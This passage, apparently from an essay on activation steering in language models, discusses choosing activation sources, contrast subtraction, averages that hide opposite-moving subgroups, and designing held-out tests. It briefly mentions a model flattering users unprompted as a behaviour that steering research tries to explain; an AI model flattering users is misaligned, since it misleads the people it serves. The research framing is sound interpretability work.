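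On 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the opposite of a word, activations from just before the answer worked far better than an average over text that included the answer. The comparison also changed how many tokens were read, so including the answer may not explain the whole difference. The vectors built from instructions, questions and answers together provide more direct evidence. Removing the direction found just before the behaviour from these vectors lowered their success by 8 to 22 percentage points.

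The last token's activation also contains information about the question and the format of the conversation. To remove it, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation from the same final question without the instruction and examples:

s̃ = s_full − s_tail

In Gemma-2-9B, vectors made by averaging succeeded 29% of the time without subtraction, 60% with an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples, and 86% with this contrast.

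These figures use the best settings found on the test questions, so they are somewhat inflated. But when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions, two kinds of pre-answer source still beat the answer-only source by 20 to 41 percentage points.

A vector may therefore fail on new prompts because its source was poorly chosen. Even a vector that works on every held-out question may not explain why a model flatters users unprompted. The best vectors capture what changes when a prompt tells or shows the model how to behave, and unprompted flattery may arise through a different mechanism.

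### An average that hides two groups

Suppose the three-number network also has the setting introduced earlier, which makes it reply either in the prompt's language or in the other one. The score keeps its usual sign under "same language" and changes sign under "other language". A researcher adds 1 to a1 on a set of English prompts:

| Setting | Share of prompts | Score before | Score after | Change in reply |
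|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 70% | −1 | 1 | English to Spanish |
| Other language | 30% | 1 | −1 | Spanish to English |

The average change is 0.7·2 − 0.3·2 = 0.8, although no prompt's score changes by 0.8. The share of Spanish replies rises from 30% to 70%, so the edit looks moderately successful. If the two settings were equally common, the average change would be 0. The researcher might then conclude that a1 does not affect the language of the reply, even though changing it switches the language every time.

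"In this model, a1 controls whether the reply is in Spanish" could therefore mean several things:

- **Raising a1 makes Spanish more common on average.** This is true for the 70–30 mix, but not for an equal mix.
- **Raising a1 produces Spanish on every English prompt.** This is false.
- **Raising a1 produces Spanish under the "same language" setting.** This is true, and it has more guidance because it states the condition.
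- **The network combines a1 with the setting to choose the language.** This is true on every prompt, and it explains both groups.

To make the last two claims, a researcher has to examine individual prompts and find what separates the groups. That condition may be hard to find in a language model, and one vector may not suit every group. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided activations into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors often pointed in quite different directions from the single vector for the whole dataset.

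Blanchard and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medicine. A treatment usually helps patients with one gene variant. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and harms others, for reasons too complicated to describe. The claim "the treatment causes recovery" covers more of the people it helps, but "the treatment causes recovery in patients with the first variant" is a safer guide for doctors. A researcher who can't say on which prompts an edit will have the wrong effect faces the same trade-off between a broader claim and a safer one.

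### Does an explanation have to generalise?

We should require an edit to generalise partly because we usually want explanations we can use again. The psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Susan Carey hold that a central function of explanations is to provide knowledge we can "export" to other cases to predict and control them. An edit that works on only one prompt gives us little to export, and it may work because of an accident, such as which letter marks the right answer.

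Almost every causal claim fails somewhere, so a requirement that an edit work beyond the prompts it was found on would need a threshold, and it is hard to see where to put it. Suppose one vector works on all English poems and another works on emails in five languages. Neither set of prompts contains the other, so we can't say which vector generalizes better without deciding which prompts matter more. A strict requirement would also exclude good explanations of rare events. If a model breaks down on one strange prompt, an edit that prevents the breakdown may help explain it even if the edit works on no other prompt.

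When we explain a single reply, it therefore seems better to treat stability across prompts as a separate virtue. An explanation of a general tendency needs no separate stability requirement, because the prompts it covers are part of the claim. If a vector v reduces the behaviour on a third of them, "v increases the behaviour on these prompts" is false as a claim about every prompt, though it may be true on average.

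### Choosing held-out tests

The right test depends on what the researcher claims:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit changed this reply | Rerun the same prompt without the edit, keeping everything else the same |
| The edit increases the behaviour on average | Fix the vector, layer and coefficient, then use new prompts of the same kind |
| The edit works on nearly every prompt of this kind | Measure the change on each new prompt and report how many move the wrong way |
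| The edit works across topics and styles | Use new topics, genres, languages and answer labels, and report each separately |
| The model normally produces the behaviour through this variable | On new prompts that produce the behaviour, set the variable to its value from matched prompts that don't, and see whether the behaviour stops |

Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 held-out prompts that included familiar conditions, new topics and new genres. Such a mixture is useful only if researchers also report results for each group separately, since success on familiar prompts can hide failures on the rest.

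A fairly small test can be enough to support the claim that an edit works on nearly every prompt. If an edit worked on only 95% of prompts, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A researcher who sees 59 successes and no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the edit works on at least 95% of prompts like those tested, provided the researcher chose the prompts at random and settled on the edit beforehand.

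Claims about language models in general also require tests on other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.
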